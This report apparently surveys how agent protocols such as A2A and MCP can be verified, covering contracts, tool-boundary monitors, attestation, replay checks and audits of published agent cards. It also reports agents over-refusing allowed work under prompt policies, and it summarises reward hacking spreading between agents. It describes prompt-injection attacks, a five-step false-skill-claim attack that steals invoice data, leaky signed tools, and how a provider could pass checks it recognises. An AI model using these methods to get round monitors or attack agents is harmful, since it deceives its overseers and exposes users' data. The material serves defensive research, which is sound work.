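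Other agents can also change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Both groups used the same models, so attestations of their weights would not have distinguished them. Because A2A connects agents that exchange messages and build on one another's work, this seriously limits what a model's test results can predict.

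### Writing the €5,000 rule as a contract

Formal contracts take a different route to conduct, by restricting what the agent may do instead of predicting what it will do.

The method goes back to Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A precondition must hold before an operation starts, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. An invariant must hold at the beginning and after every operation. The €5,000 rule might look like this:

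```text
operation pay(invoice, payee, amount_in_euros)

precondition:
    amount_in_euros > 0
    and (amount_in_euros <= 5000
         or approved(invoice, payee, amount_in_euros))

postcondition:
    the log has one new entry, with this invoice, payee and amount

invariant:
    every log entry above 5000 has an earlier approval
    for the same invoice, payee and amount
```

The log starts empty, so the invariant holds at the beginning. Each payment adds one entry, and the precondition allows only entries that keep the invariant true. The invariant therefore holds after any number of payments, whatever the language model outputs.

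This argument holds only if `pay` is the sole way to move the money, nobody can alter the log, and the agent can't write its own approvals. If the agent also has a tool that opens the bank's website, the contract doesn't stop it from moving the money there.

Writing the rule down also exposes an ambiguity in the card's phrase "never pays more than €5,000", which the provider and the company may have understood differently without noticing. The precondition limits each payment, so an agent could settle a €9,000 invoice in two payments of €4,500. If the company wants to prevent this, the contract must limit the total paid on each invoice, or to each supplier within some period.

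A rule is more or less firm depending on where the developer puts it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how programs use language models, distinguishes three levels. A rule is "prompt-only" if the developer only tells the model about it, "code-checked" if the program tests the model's output and rejects violations, and "capability-bound" if the model lacks the means to break it. For the €5,000 limit, the three levels would be a sentence in the system prompt, a test inside `pay`, and a bank credential that does not work for payments above €5,000.

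### Proof before running

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run a program safely without trusting its producer. The recipient publishes a safety policy. The producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient's computer checks every step of the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one may be hard. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes the method as shifting the burden of proof from the recipient to the untrusted producer. The recipient doesn't need to know who the producer is, because a valid proof shows that the program obeys the policy regardless of who sent it.

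This scheme is hard to apply to the invoice agent because nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never request a €9,000 payment. The firm could instead prove that the ordinary code around the model refuses such a payment for every possible request. That is much easier, though formal proof still takes skilled labor. The company would then face the hosted-agent gap again, and would need attestation to show that the running program is the one the proof covers.

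Several recent designs attach the proof to each action instead of the whole program. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent must submit a proof with every tool call, showing that none of the call's possible effects would break the contract. A separate checker, the Airlock, blocks any call without a valid proof. The agent can change its plans freely because the Airlock checks only the current call. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) also chains the steps together, so that each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended.

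Such proofs are only as reliable as their description of the tools. If the payment tool is described as taking amounts in euros but actually takes them in pounds, a payment can exceed the limit even though the proof contains no errors.

### Enforcement at the tool boundary

A simpler method is to let the agent propose any action and have a monitor check each one just before it runs. The monitor sits between the agent and its tools and receives the name of each tool the agent calls and the values passed to that tool.

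Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built an early system of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions to check and an action to take if the conditions hold. In their notation, the invoice rule could be:

```text
rule @inspect_large_payment
trigger
    Pay
check
    amount_above_5000
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

A developer writes `amount_above_5000` as a short function that returns true or false. When the agent proposes a payment of €6,000, the monitor pauses the payment and prompts a person to allow or stop it.

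Wang and colleagues reported that their rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs a coding agent tried to run in tests. With the rules in place, a simulated household robot carried out none of the test's hazardous instructions, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. The checks took milliseconds. The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in each test, so the results show how well good rules work when the risks are already known. Rules written by a language model prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios.

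An AgentSpec rule concerns one moment, but many policies depend on the order of events. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) presented ContrAgent, which tracks the whole sequence of calls. In one of their examples, which is close to the €5,000 rule, a refund needs an earlier approval and may not exceed a fixed amount. They tested the system on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including tasks that the written policy allowed and tasks that it forbade.

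| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the policy in the prompt prevented most violations, but it also made the agent refuse much of the work it should have done. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%, because it does not rely on the model to decide what to block. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

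In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a plan, and a program verifier proves that every path through it obeys the rules before the agent runs it. Because the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each call during the run. *SOTERIA* reports no violations across 207 tasks and four models. On the same tasks, between 46.5% and 93% of AgentSpec's runs were free of violations, depending on the model and the type of task.

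The perfect score was due to the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, checking the plans in advance reduced violations only from 13 to 10, while turning on the monitor reduced them to zero. The plans helped the agent finish its work by showing it another permitted route after the monitor blocked a call. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 88% of the time with the full system and 56% with the best alternative.

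The "no violations" result covers only the rules as He and colleagues had encoded them. They used the same rules to run the monitor and to measure its success, and while auditing the results they corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. A monitor enforces a badly written rule as reliably as a correct one, so the perfect score is good evidence that enforcement works, but not that the rules captured everything the airline's policy required.

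### A monitor on someone else's machine

All three systems run on the same machine as the agent. The invoice agent runs on the provider's machine, so the company cannot tell whether the provider has switched the monitor off.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) combines attestation with enforcement. A public wrapper program contains the checks, and the provider's private agent runs inside it. With each answer, the hardware signs a new report containing a measurement of the wrapper and a hash of the answer. The client compares the measurement with the wrapper's published code. The client can then confirm that its request went through the known checks without the provider having to reveal the agent.

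This combination can help enforce the promises that the company cannot enforce through its bank. Suppose the firm promises not to share invoices with anyone else. The wrapper could block every outgoing message except those to the company and its bank. If the company encrypts its invoices so that only the attested wrapper can read them, the provider cannot avoid the checks by running another copy without them. The company could protect a payment credential the same way. A provider that has extracted an attestation key could still get around these protections, and the checks may miss some violations.

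Some promises are harder to monitor than others, wherever the monitor runs. A monitor can enforce "Never pays above €5,000 without approval" by blocking the call that would break it. Computer scientists call this a safety property, because every violation happens at a definite moment. "Deletes every invoice after use" is harder to check, because an agent that has not deleted an invoice yet may still do so. Xiao and colleagues handle such promises by reminding the agent of outstanding duties and recording a failure if the session ends before it has fulfilled them. A contract can also set a deadline, such as deletion within 24 hours, so that the monitor can check at that point.

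### What Rice's theorem rules out

A protocol cannot require every agent to pass a universal checker, a program that reads any agent's code and decides whether its behavior claims are true, because Rice's theorem shows that no such program can exist. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

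The payment limit shows why. Take any program `p` that cannot make payments itself, and build this agent around it:

```python
def agent():
    run(p)
    pay(9000)
```

The agent pays €9,000 only if `p` eventually finishes. A checker that could always determine whether an agent will break the limit could therefore determine whether any given program `p` will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so such a checker cannot exist.

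The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but searching every state of a real machine would take far too long to be practical.

The theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting any program it cannot prove safe, even if the program is safe. Proof-carrying code does this, so a producer who can't find a proof has to rewrite the program or withhold it.

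Enforcement also avoids the problem, because the monitor checks each payment when the agent proposes it. If the agent proposes a payment of €9,000, the monitor compares the amount with the €5,000 threshold and checks for an approval. In the example above, the monitor would block the payment if `p` ever finished, so nobody has to determine in advance whether `p` will finish.

So the theorem is a good reason for a protocol's designers not to demand a universal test of agents, but it isn't a reason to reject formal contracts. The designers could require a provider to supply a proof that clients can check, or a monitor that clients can verify through attestation.

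### Acting in the client's interest

A more serious problem is that even a perfect monitor can only check conditions that someone has managed to specify formally. Suppose the firm's card also said that the agent "acts in the client's interest". The company would probably care about this claim more than about the €5,000 limit, but nobody could write it as a precondition.

A monitor can compare an amount with a limit because it has both numbers. Whether a payment serves the company depends on facts that may not be in the call, such as whether the goods arrived, whether the supplier overcharged, or whether the company needs the cash more next week. It also depends on what else the agent could have done. Even with all the facts, the finance director and the purchasing manager might disagree about whether to pay early for a 2% discount. There is no agreed property for an algorithm to decide, so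 Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle here.

The company can replace the broad promise with narrower rules. The agent must not pay the same invoice twice, must match each invoice to an order, and must get approval before paying into a new bank account. The monitor can enforce each rule if it has the necessary records. Together the rules would prevent a good deal of harm, but an agent could obey them all and still choose a supplier that charges twice the market price.

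ContrAgent's results show the same gap. In one test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in material that agents read. Their general contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18% to 5.3%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted to distract it or change its answer to the user. In the rest, the attacker steered the agent into a call whose values were all legitimate, so the monitor detected no violation.

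The company could use a language model to review each payment, since a model can judge cases that no rule describes. Its verdict would be an opinion and might change from one run to the next. In the customer-service tests, the judging model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but the agent it supervised completed only 24% of the tasks that the policy allowed.

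## Formal analysis and laboratory tests of agent protocols

Like a formal contract, which sets limits on one agent, a protocol is a set of rules that researchers can write out formally. They can then search for a sequence of messages that obeys every rule and still does harm. In December 2025, the MCP security survey *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) described formal verification as a largely open problem, and the main studies of MCP and A2A followed within a year. Other researchers have built prototypes of stricter protocols and attacked them in the laboratory.

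### Turning A2A into a state machine

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes version 1.0 of the A2A specification. To find out what an attacker could do without breaking any rule, it assumes that every party follows every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed agent cards. Any attack that still works under these assumptions is one that full compliance with A2A does not prevent.

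The researchers used language models for most of the reading, and people checked the results between stages. The first pass extracted definitions, such as the states a task can be in, and the second extracted rules containing words like MUST and MAY. After merging the two sets and checking them against the specification, the researchers had 929 statements, of which 283 described a state or a change of state. Most of the others covered matters such as which fields a message must contain.

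The researchers built a state machine from the 283 statements, which lists the situations an exchange can be in and the events that lead from one to another. Without duplicates, the state machine had 37 states and 76 transitions. For example, a task moves from "working" to an interrupted state when the agent needs credentials, and returns to "working" once the client supplies them.

The models then searched the map for missing checks, such as a sensitive transition that requires no authorization. For each suspected flaw, they had to trace the attack through the map and confirm that no rule in the specification forbade it. Three of the researchers reviewed the remaining candidates by hand and confirmed 11 vulnerabilities.

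Only two of the 11 flaws directly concern claims on an agent card: A2A has no way to verify skills, and it leaves a gap in how clients decide which signing keys to trust. Among the others, a client that learns the identifier of another client's conversation can add a task to it and get an answer based on that client's confidential history. An interrupted task can also wait forever because A2A sets no time limit. Proving every claim on every card would therefore leave most of the flaws unfixed.

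### A false skill claim that breaks no rule

The attack that Lotfi and colleagues call "unattested skill claims" uses only ordinary A2A messages. Against the purchasing company it might go like this:

1. An attacker publishes an agent whose card advertises invoice processing, and signs the card with a genuine key.
2. The company's purchasing agent finds the card, verifies the signature and chooses the agent for its advertised skill.
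3. The purchasing agent logs in as the card directs and sends a batch of invoices, with the suppliers' prices and bank details.
4. The attacker's agent accepts the task, copies the data and returns invented results, such as a list that marks every invoice as correct.
5. The task ends in the "completed" state, and the purchasing agent passes the results to an accounting agent.

Every message is valid, so neither the purchasing agent nor the accounting agent receives an error.

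To fix this, Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party vouch for the skill by signing an attestation that links it to the agent's identity and signing key for a limited period. Under their proposal, an agent MAY carry such an attestation. A client MUST verify one before delegating a sensitive task, and MUST NOT take the third party's key from an address on the card. The last rule stops an impostor who puts its own key address in the `jku` field.

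The proposal puts the main duty on the client, which has the most to lose from a false claim. It also spares agents that do harmless work, such as translating public web pages. But it doesn't settle who should vouch for an agent, or how thoroughly they should examine it before signing. The researchers acknowledge that the attestation does not cover behavior at run time. For example, the provider could change the invoice agent's prompt after a third party has tested it.

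The researchers also checked the fix with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy found a case that violated the required property under A2A's existing protections. Adding the attestation restored the property. This is good evidence that the rule's logic works, but not that third parties would judge agents correctly.

### What 73.3% precision leaves open

Over five runs, the search produced 17 candidate vulnerabilities. The automated check rejected one. Among the other 16, human reviewers found one duplicate and four false alarms, in which an existing rule prevented the attack. The remaining 11 were real vulnerabilities, a precision of 73.3% among the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automated check.

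About one in four of the distinct findings that passed the automated check was wrong, so A2A's maintainers should have a person verify each finding before changing the specification. Verification took about 15 minutes per finding, and one run of the whole process cost $40.97 in model fees, so the maintainers could afford to repeat the analysis for every new version. The state machine seems worth building, because when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, all nine attacks it suggested were wrong.

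Precision does not measure how many vulnerabilities the search missed. The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real vulnerabilities found. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires the share found to be 100%. The score must therefore count only vulnerabilities that the tool itself had proposed, so the number of others in A2A is unknown.

Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about the two flaws they considered most severe, which did not include the false skill claim. The maintainers are working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

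### Two meanings of "attestation"

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, against 11 properties and recorded 35 failures. It used model checking, in which a program explores every sequence of steps that a small model allows and reports one that breaks a required property. MCP failed and A2A passed on the property the paper calls "capability attestation".

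The two groups define attestation differently, which is why this seems to contradict the finding that A2A's skill claims are unattested. *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper by Zheng and Zhang (2026), defines attestation as a cryptographic link between a description and the agent that declares it. A signed card can meet that definition even if every skill on it is false. A protocol that required "attestation" without defining it might therefore produce only signed manifests.

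The models were small. The A2A model had four agents, three capabilities and eight messages, and each search was limited to 12 operations. A failure in such a model gives researchers a concrete example to test, while a pass means only that no failure occurs within those limits. Zheng and colleagues tried to reproduce ten failures in the MCP and A2A software kits and succeeded with nine.

One of those nine suggests that a MUST in a specification doesn't guarantee the behavior it requires. According to the study, servers MUST sanitize tool outputs under MCP's specification, but MCP's official kit passed on all five of the researchers' malicious texts unchanged. One reason is that nobody has a reliable method for removing malicious instructions from ordinary language. A rule about signatures is more likely to work because a software kit can carry it out exactly.

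More failures appeared when the researchers joined protocols in pairs. Of the 43 security properties they checked across eight combinations, 30 failed. In one case, instructions hidden in the output of an MCP tool led an agent to delegate work over A2A with more authority than the original task allowed. Neither specification makes anyone responsible for preventing this. The Agent Network Protocol has built-in identity checks and encryption, but a model that joined it to MCP still failed three of four properties.

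### Binding an agent to its tool list

A third party's judgment of an agent goes out of date when the agent changes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) addresses one such change, the addition of new tools.

In Zhou's design, an agent's certificate names its model and contains a hash of its tool list. The list gives each tool's identifier, version, permissions and code hash. When the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. Suppose an authority certifies the invoice agent with one tool for reading invoices and another for paying them. If the agent later adds a web browser, the hashes no longer match, and the verifier refuses access until a responsible person or organization authorizes the change.

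For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and input format, so the tool's maker can change the code without changing the hash. The verifier also needs an accurate copy of the current list. A company that runs its own gateway between an agent and its tools can compile the list itself, but the provider of a hosted agent could keep submitting an outdated list.

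### One unverifiable agent in a chain

A certificate that names a model does not show that the agent runs that model. Zhou suggests checking this by replay, which means running the declared model again on a recorded input and comparing the new output with the original. Hardware attestation could serve the same purpose.

Zhou proves that when agents work in a chain, one agent that nobody can check by replay breaks verification for every agent after it. Suppose one agent reads invoice amounts and a second makes the payments. The first agent, whose model nobody can verify, reports €4,900 for a €900 invoice, and the second pays €4,900. Replaying the second agent produces the same payment, because it handled its input correctly, so the replay cannot show that the input was wrong. Any later agent that relies on the payment record inherits the error.

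The theorem concerns only whether someone can trace a result back to a trusted source, so later checks still have some value. A monitor on the paying agent would still block a €9,000 payment, whoever supplied the figure. The company can also repair the chain by having a person check the reported amounts against the invoices. The theorem is an argument against making verification optional in a protocol, because an agent that opts out also weakens the evidence about compliant agents that use its work.

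### What 100 passed checks prove

Replaying every job would roughly double the cost of running the model, so a verifier would normally replay a sample. Zhou derives an upper limit on how often an agent that passes every check could still depart from its declared model.

Let `p` be the share of jobs on which the agent's output would fail the comparison. One randomly chosen job passes with probability `1 − p`, and `n` independent jobs all pass with probability `(1 − p)^n`. The verifier chooses a small probability `α` and rules out any `p` that would make a perfect record less likely than `α`. The values that remain satisfy:

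```text
(1 − p)^n ≥ α
    1 − p ≥ α^(1/n)
        p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)
```

Zhou calls the upper limit on this failure rate ε and writes the result as ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n). For 100 passed checks and α = 0.05, the hundredth root of 0.05 is about 0.9705, so the limit is 0.0295, or about 3%. An agent with a higher true failure rate would pass 100 checks in a row less than 5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent and randomly sampled from the agent's real work, and that the agent's behavior doesn't change. The last assumption is the weakest when the provider is dishonest. A provider that can recognize the checks can pass any number of them by running the declared model for those jobs and another model for everything else.

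Even when the assumptions hold, 3% is a loose limit for payments because it allows nearly 300 departures in 10,000 invoices. An agent that departs from its model on one invoice in 1,000 would pass 100 random checks about 90% of the time. The verifier would need about 3,000 passed checks to lower the limit to 0.1%.

Zhou's main measure is the share of characters that match, with a suggested pass threshold of 98% for agents that write code. Changing €4,900 to €9,900 in a long payment report alters only one character, so replay is much better at detecting a different model than a wrong payment.

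Zhou tested detection by training three kinds of hidden malicious behavior into three small open models. With only ten prompts, replay caught the altered models about 99% of the time, because the training had also changed their answers to ordinary prompts. Zhou leaves open whether an attacker could substitute a model whose ordinary answers differ less from the original's.

### Models that do not repeat themselves

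Replay requires a model to give nearly the same answer twice. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers on six types of task at temperature zero, and made 15,120 comparisons between outputs.

| Model | Average share of characters matching when the model repeats a prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
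| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Outputs from different models matched on 11.4% of their characters on average, so a repeat run of Kimi K2.5 was only slightly more similar to the original than another model's answer would be. At the best single threshold for all nine models, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions added up to about 43%. Zhou recommends combining four similarity measures to reduce these errors.

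The 3% limit requires a perfect record, which makes false alarms a serious problem. An honest agent that fails 1% of its comparisons has only a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row. The limit is practical only for models that reproduce their outputs almost exactly.

All nine models are now old, and their scores can't be used to predict how current models would score. But the three that reason at length before answering, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5, all scored about 0.4 or lower. Many newer models also reason this way, so replay may work poorly for them too.

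### How fast the checks run

Checking certificates and signed tokens takes much less computation than replay. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a signed token that records who authorized a task and what each agent may do. An agent that passes work on can narrow the permissions but not widen them. If the purchasing agent gives another agent permission only to read invoices, a payment tool that checks the token will refuse that agent's calls. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an MCP extension that adds certificates and message authentication.

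| Design | What the verifier checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, basic version | Certificate chain and tool-list hash | 97 µs |
| Zhou, private version | Proof that reveals only selected parts of the certificate | 13.8 ms |
| Prakash, single token | Signature and permissions | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Prakash, five delegations | Every signature and permission in the chain | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
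| Maloyan and Namiot | Certificate and authenticated message | 8.3 ms at first, 2.4 ms once the certificate is in memory |

Zhou's private version lets a provider prove that its agent has a valid certificate without showing competitors which tools the agent uses. It takes 13.8 ms, about 140 times as long as the basic version, but that is still short compared with the time a language model takes to answer. When Prakash had two agents work together using Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating and checking the tokens took 2.35 ms out of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%.

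Prakash measured this over ten runs on a single machine, so the figure doesn't account for real network conditions. Even if the time were many times longer, users would hardly notice it, so computing time is a poor argument against requiring signatures or certificates.

### Attacks that the prototypes stop

Prakash attacked AIP in six ways, 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks, including forged and expired tokens. It missed the other two, in which an agent delegated work more times than allowed or gave no reason for delegating. The repetitions add little, because a correct signature check returns the same result every time. An agent using AIP could still give a false reason for delegating.

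AIP would not enforce the €5,000 limit by itself either. A token can include a spending ceiling, but the verifier does not track the agent's total spending. Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agent.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a comparable system for MCP from the company Enclawed. Before using a server, the client fetches a signed document stating what sensitivity of data the server may handle, and checks the signature against keys the operator chose in advance. The client also blocks every tool the operator has not listed for that server. Metere had a language model generate attacks, and the system blocked all 27,025 distinct disguised tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. Correct code should block such attacks however inventive they are, because it accepts only exact names and valid signatures. The testing did expose a weakness in an earlier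 version, which did not properly tie a signed document to the server presenting it.

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on MCP servers with three models from 2024. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time under ordinary MCP and 12.4% with AttestMCP. But AttestMCP combines its certificates with other defenses, such as labels that show which server wrote a request and restrictions on passing data between servers. The study doesn't measure how much the certificates alone reduced attacks.

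Isolation between servers probably accounts for much of the improvement. The success rate of attacks that spread from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, the largest drop for any attack type. In the researchers' separate test of isolation, the rate was also 8.7% when the client blocked all data flow between servers, but agents then completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without isolation. Under AttestMCP's default setting, in which the client asks the user for permission instead, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time. The matching 8.7% figures suggest that the main result came from blocking all data flow, so the default would probably give users less protection.

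Even these figures depend on users reading each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot warn that people may get used to clicking "Allow". Their tests also did not include attackers who adapt to AttestMCP.

### Work for the people who run the system

The prototypes depend on people and organizations that the experiments did not include. Under AttestMCP, platform companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains would issue certificates after checking that a publisher controls its web domain or software registry account, and would have to revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency. Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP as an add-on to the client, so their test does not show whether several companies could run such a service together.

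The other designs have similar gaps. AIP has no working system for revoking keys and relies on tokens that expire within an hour. Zhou assumes that nobody has compromised the certificate authorities.

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes less than 100 µs. That figure covers only computing time, and the design also requires a responsible person or organization to authorize changes. Zhou suggests reducing this work by approving a range of versions in advance. The invoice agent could then receive new code that nobody has reviewed, which weakens the protection the tool hash was meant to provide.

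Metere's system also needs an operator to choose trusted keys and list the permitted tools for each server. It can still restrict tool calls when a server's owner does not cooperate. Public MCP servers, including Google's server for Gmail, do not publish the signed document, so Enclawed relies on its own signed configuration and tool list for Gmail. In a live test, the client sent a permitted request to Google and blocked a request for an unlisted tool before it reached the network.

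### Genuine tools that leak

As Metere and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge, their designs do not stop an approved server from misbehaving.

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested a correctly signed MCP tool that did its advertised job while hiding confidential data in requests to a permitted destination. They ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defense from Meta that controls which files and destinations a tool may use. The defense blocked a direct transfer to a forbidden address but missed the hidden leak in every trial, because it is not designed to check which data a tool sends to a permitted address.

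Aun and colleagues propose running each call in disposable copies of the tool and giving each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to receive, so a malicious tool has nothing else to leak. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while other defenses leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10–49 ms.

This method does not require the company to trust the publisher or inspect the code, but it works only for tools the company runs itself. With the hosted invoice agent, the company can limit what might leak by choosing which invoices to send.

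## Measurements of deployed agents and tool servers

Laboratory attacks show only what a dishonest provider could do. To measure how often the descriptions of real agents and tools are wrong, researchers have collected agent cards from the web and tool servers from MCP's official registry, a public catalogue where anyone can list a server.

### How many agents publish a card

Public agent cards are rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched companies that offer their services to other software, where agents are more likely. Of the 20,185 web hosts that responded, only hosts belonging to 65 providers served a card. The site veda.ng checked 28 major consumer and business domains in August 2026 and found none.

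Such searches miss cards that a company shares only with partners or uses inside its own network. That gap may be large. Of the 30 prominent agents that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers, six support A2A, and all six are enterprise platforms.

Only 10 of Lane's 65 cards passed every format check, and 41 failed at least one serious check, for example by giving a list where A2A requires an object. Fifteen providers still published their card at an address that A2A had dropped and that current clients do not check. Lane's checks seem partly out of date, because they flag cards for containing `supportedInterfaces`, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list as a required field in version 1.0. Fewer than 41 cards therefore probably have serious errors.

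Lane blames the errors on providers having no tool to check whether their cards worked. A signing rule would have the same problem unless clients or catalogues tested the signatures and reported failures.

Neither Lane nor Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report how many cards are signed, so there is no good estimate of how many providers a signing rule would affect. The nearest evidence is from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of its 30 agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests so that websites can check where they came from. Signing seems to be uncommon where nobody requires it, though a company may have different reasons for signing a card than for signing a request. Few public cards exist, so a signing rule would break few of them if A2A adopted it soon.

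### Screening cards by their text

Two annotators working for Guirao Aguilera and colleagues read all 310 cards for signs of manipulation. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion. They classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. One description, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, included an instruction amid ordinary marketing text that Einstein "should be the top recommendation".

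The annotators judged only the text, so "benign" means that a card does not appear to manipulate its reader. If the invoice agent's card stated the €5,000 limit in plain language and the agent ignored that limit, the card would still count as benign.

The researchers then gave the same cards to nine language models, counting both the suspicious and the malicious cards as untrustworthy. They also tested the models on 260 invented cards, each containing an attack. The results for five of the nine show how much the verdicts depend on which model judges the cards.

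| Judge | Untrustworthy cards caught, of 28 | Benign cards flagged, of 282 | Precision | Attacks caught on invented cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% | 81.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 39% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 agreed with the annotators most often. It caught 89% of the untrustworthy cards and wrongly flagged only 5% of the benign ones, yet more than a third of its warnings were false:

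```text
precision = correct warnings / all warnings
          = 25 / (25 + 14)
          = 25 / 39
          ≈ 64%
```

Benign cards outnumbered untrustworthy ones by ten to one, so even a small error rate on benign cards produced many false warnings. Precision would fall further if untrustworthy cards were rarer. If 100 cards out of 10,000 were untrustworthy and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would catch about 89 of them and wrongly flag about 491 of the 9,900 benign cards, for a precision of about 15%. A rule that clients MUST reject flagged cards would then mostly turn away honest agents. Sending the 580 flagged cards to a human reviewer would be more reasonable.

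These error rates are uncertain. The sample had only 28 untrustworthy cards, so in a larger collection GPT-5.5 could plausibly catch between about 73% and 96% of such cards.

A judge's score on one set of cards also poorly predicts its score on another. Mistral Nemo caught nearly all of the untrustworthy real cards but only about a quarter of the attacks on the invented ones. Part of the difference comes from stricter scoring of the invented cards, where a judge got no credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious. But Mistral Nemo also missed most of the invented cards for which either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted. In another test, the researchers inserted 600 attacks into copies of 60 real benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the attacks and flagged one of the 60 originals.

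Two clients that screen the same card with different language models may get different answers, which doesn't happen when both correctly check a signature. A protocol that required this screening would therefore have to specify which models are good enough and keep that list up to date. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they too can assess only what the card contains.

### Required and optional fields

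MCP's registry allows a rough comparison between a field that the protocol requires and one that it leaves optional. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that users install on their own machines from npm, a large catalogue of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each server once, without supplying credentials or making repairs. Of the 400, 195 started and completed MCP's opening exchange, 150 failed to, 53 needed credentials and two were no longer available.

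The working servers offered 2,766 tools. MCP requires each tool to have an input schema, and Afsar found no fatal errors in these schemas. Safety annotations such as `readOnlyHint` are optional, and 58.8% of the tools had none. Each server had annotations on either all its tools or none, which suggests that developers add them out of habit or through a template rather than deciding tool by tool.

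The comparison is some evidence that requiring annotations would make them more common, but a requirement might not bring them close to 100%, because the two fields differ in other ways too. A model can't call a tool reliably without the schema, which specifies the tool's inputs, so a developer who gets it badly wrong soon notices. Software kits can also generate schemas from a tool's code, while somebody has to judge whether an action is destructive. Some servers with broken schemas may also have failed to start, in which case Afsar could not examine their tools.

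MCP does not require tool descriptions, yet 2,759 of the 2,766 tools had one, presumably because models rely on descriptions to choose tools. Developers will fill in an optional field if it brings them users, so clients might get more annotations by rewarding developers who add them, for example by skipping unnecessary prompts, although this would also reward false annotations.

Requiring annotations would guarantee only that they are present. A developer who did not care about them could copy the same four values onto every tool. Afsar did not test whether the annotated tools behaved as described.

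Afsar's sample also comes from a shrinking share of the registry. Between 14 July and 22 August 2026, the registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135, or about 195 a day. The share available only as hosted services rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, overtaking the share that users can only install. Users of hosted-only servers have no program to hash, so reproducible builds alone are already of little use to clients for about half the registry.

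### Descriptions that do not match the code

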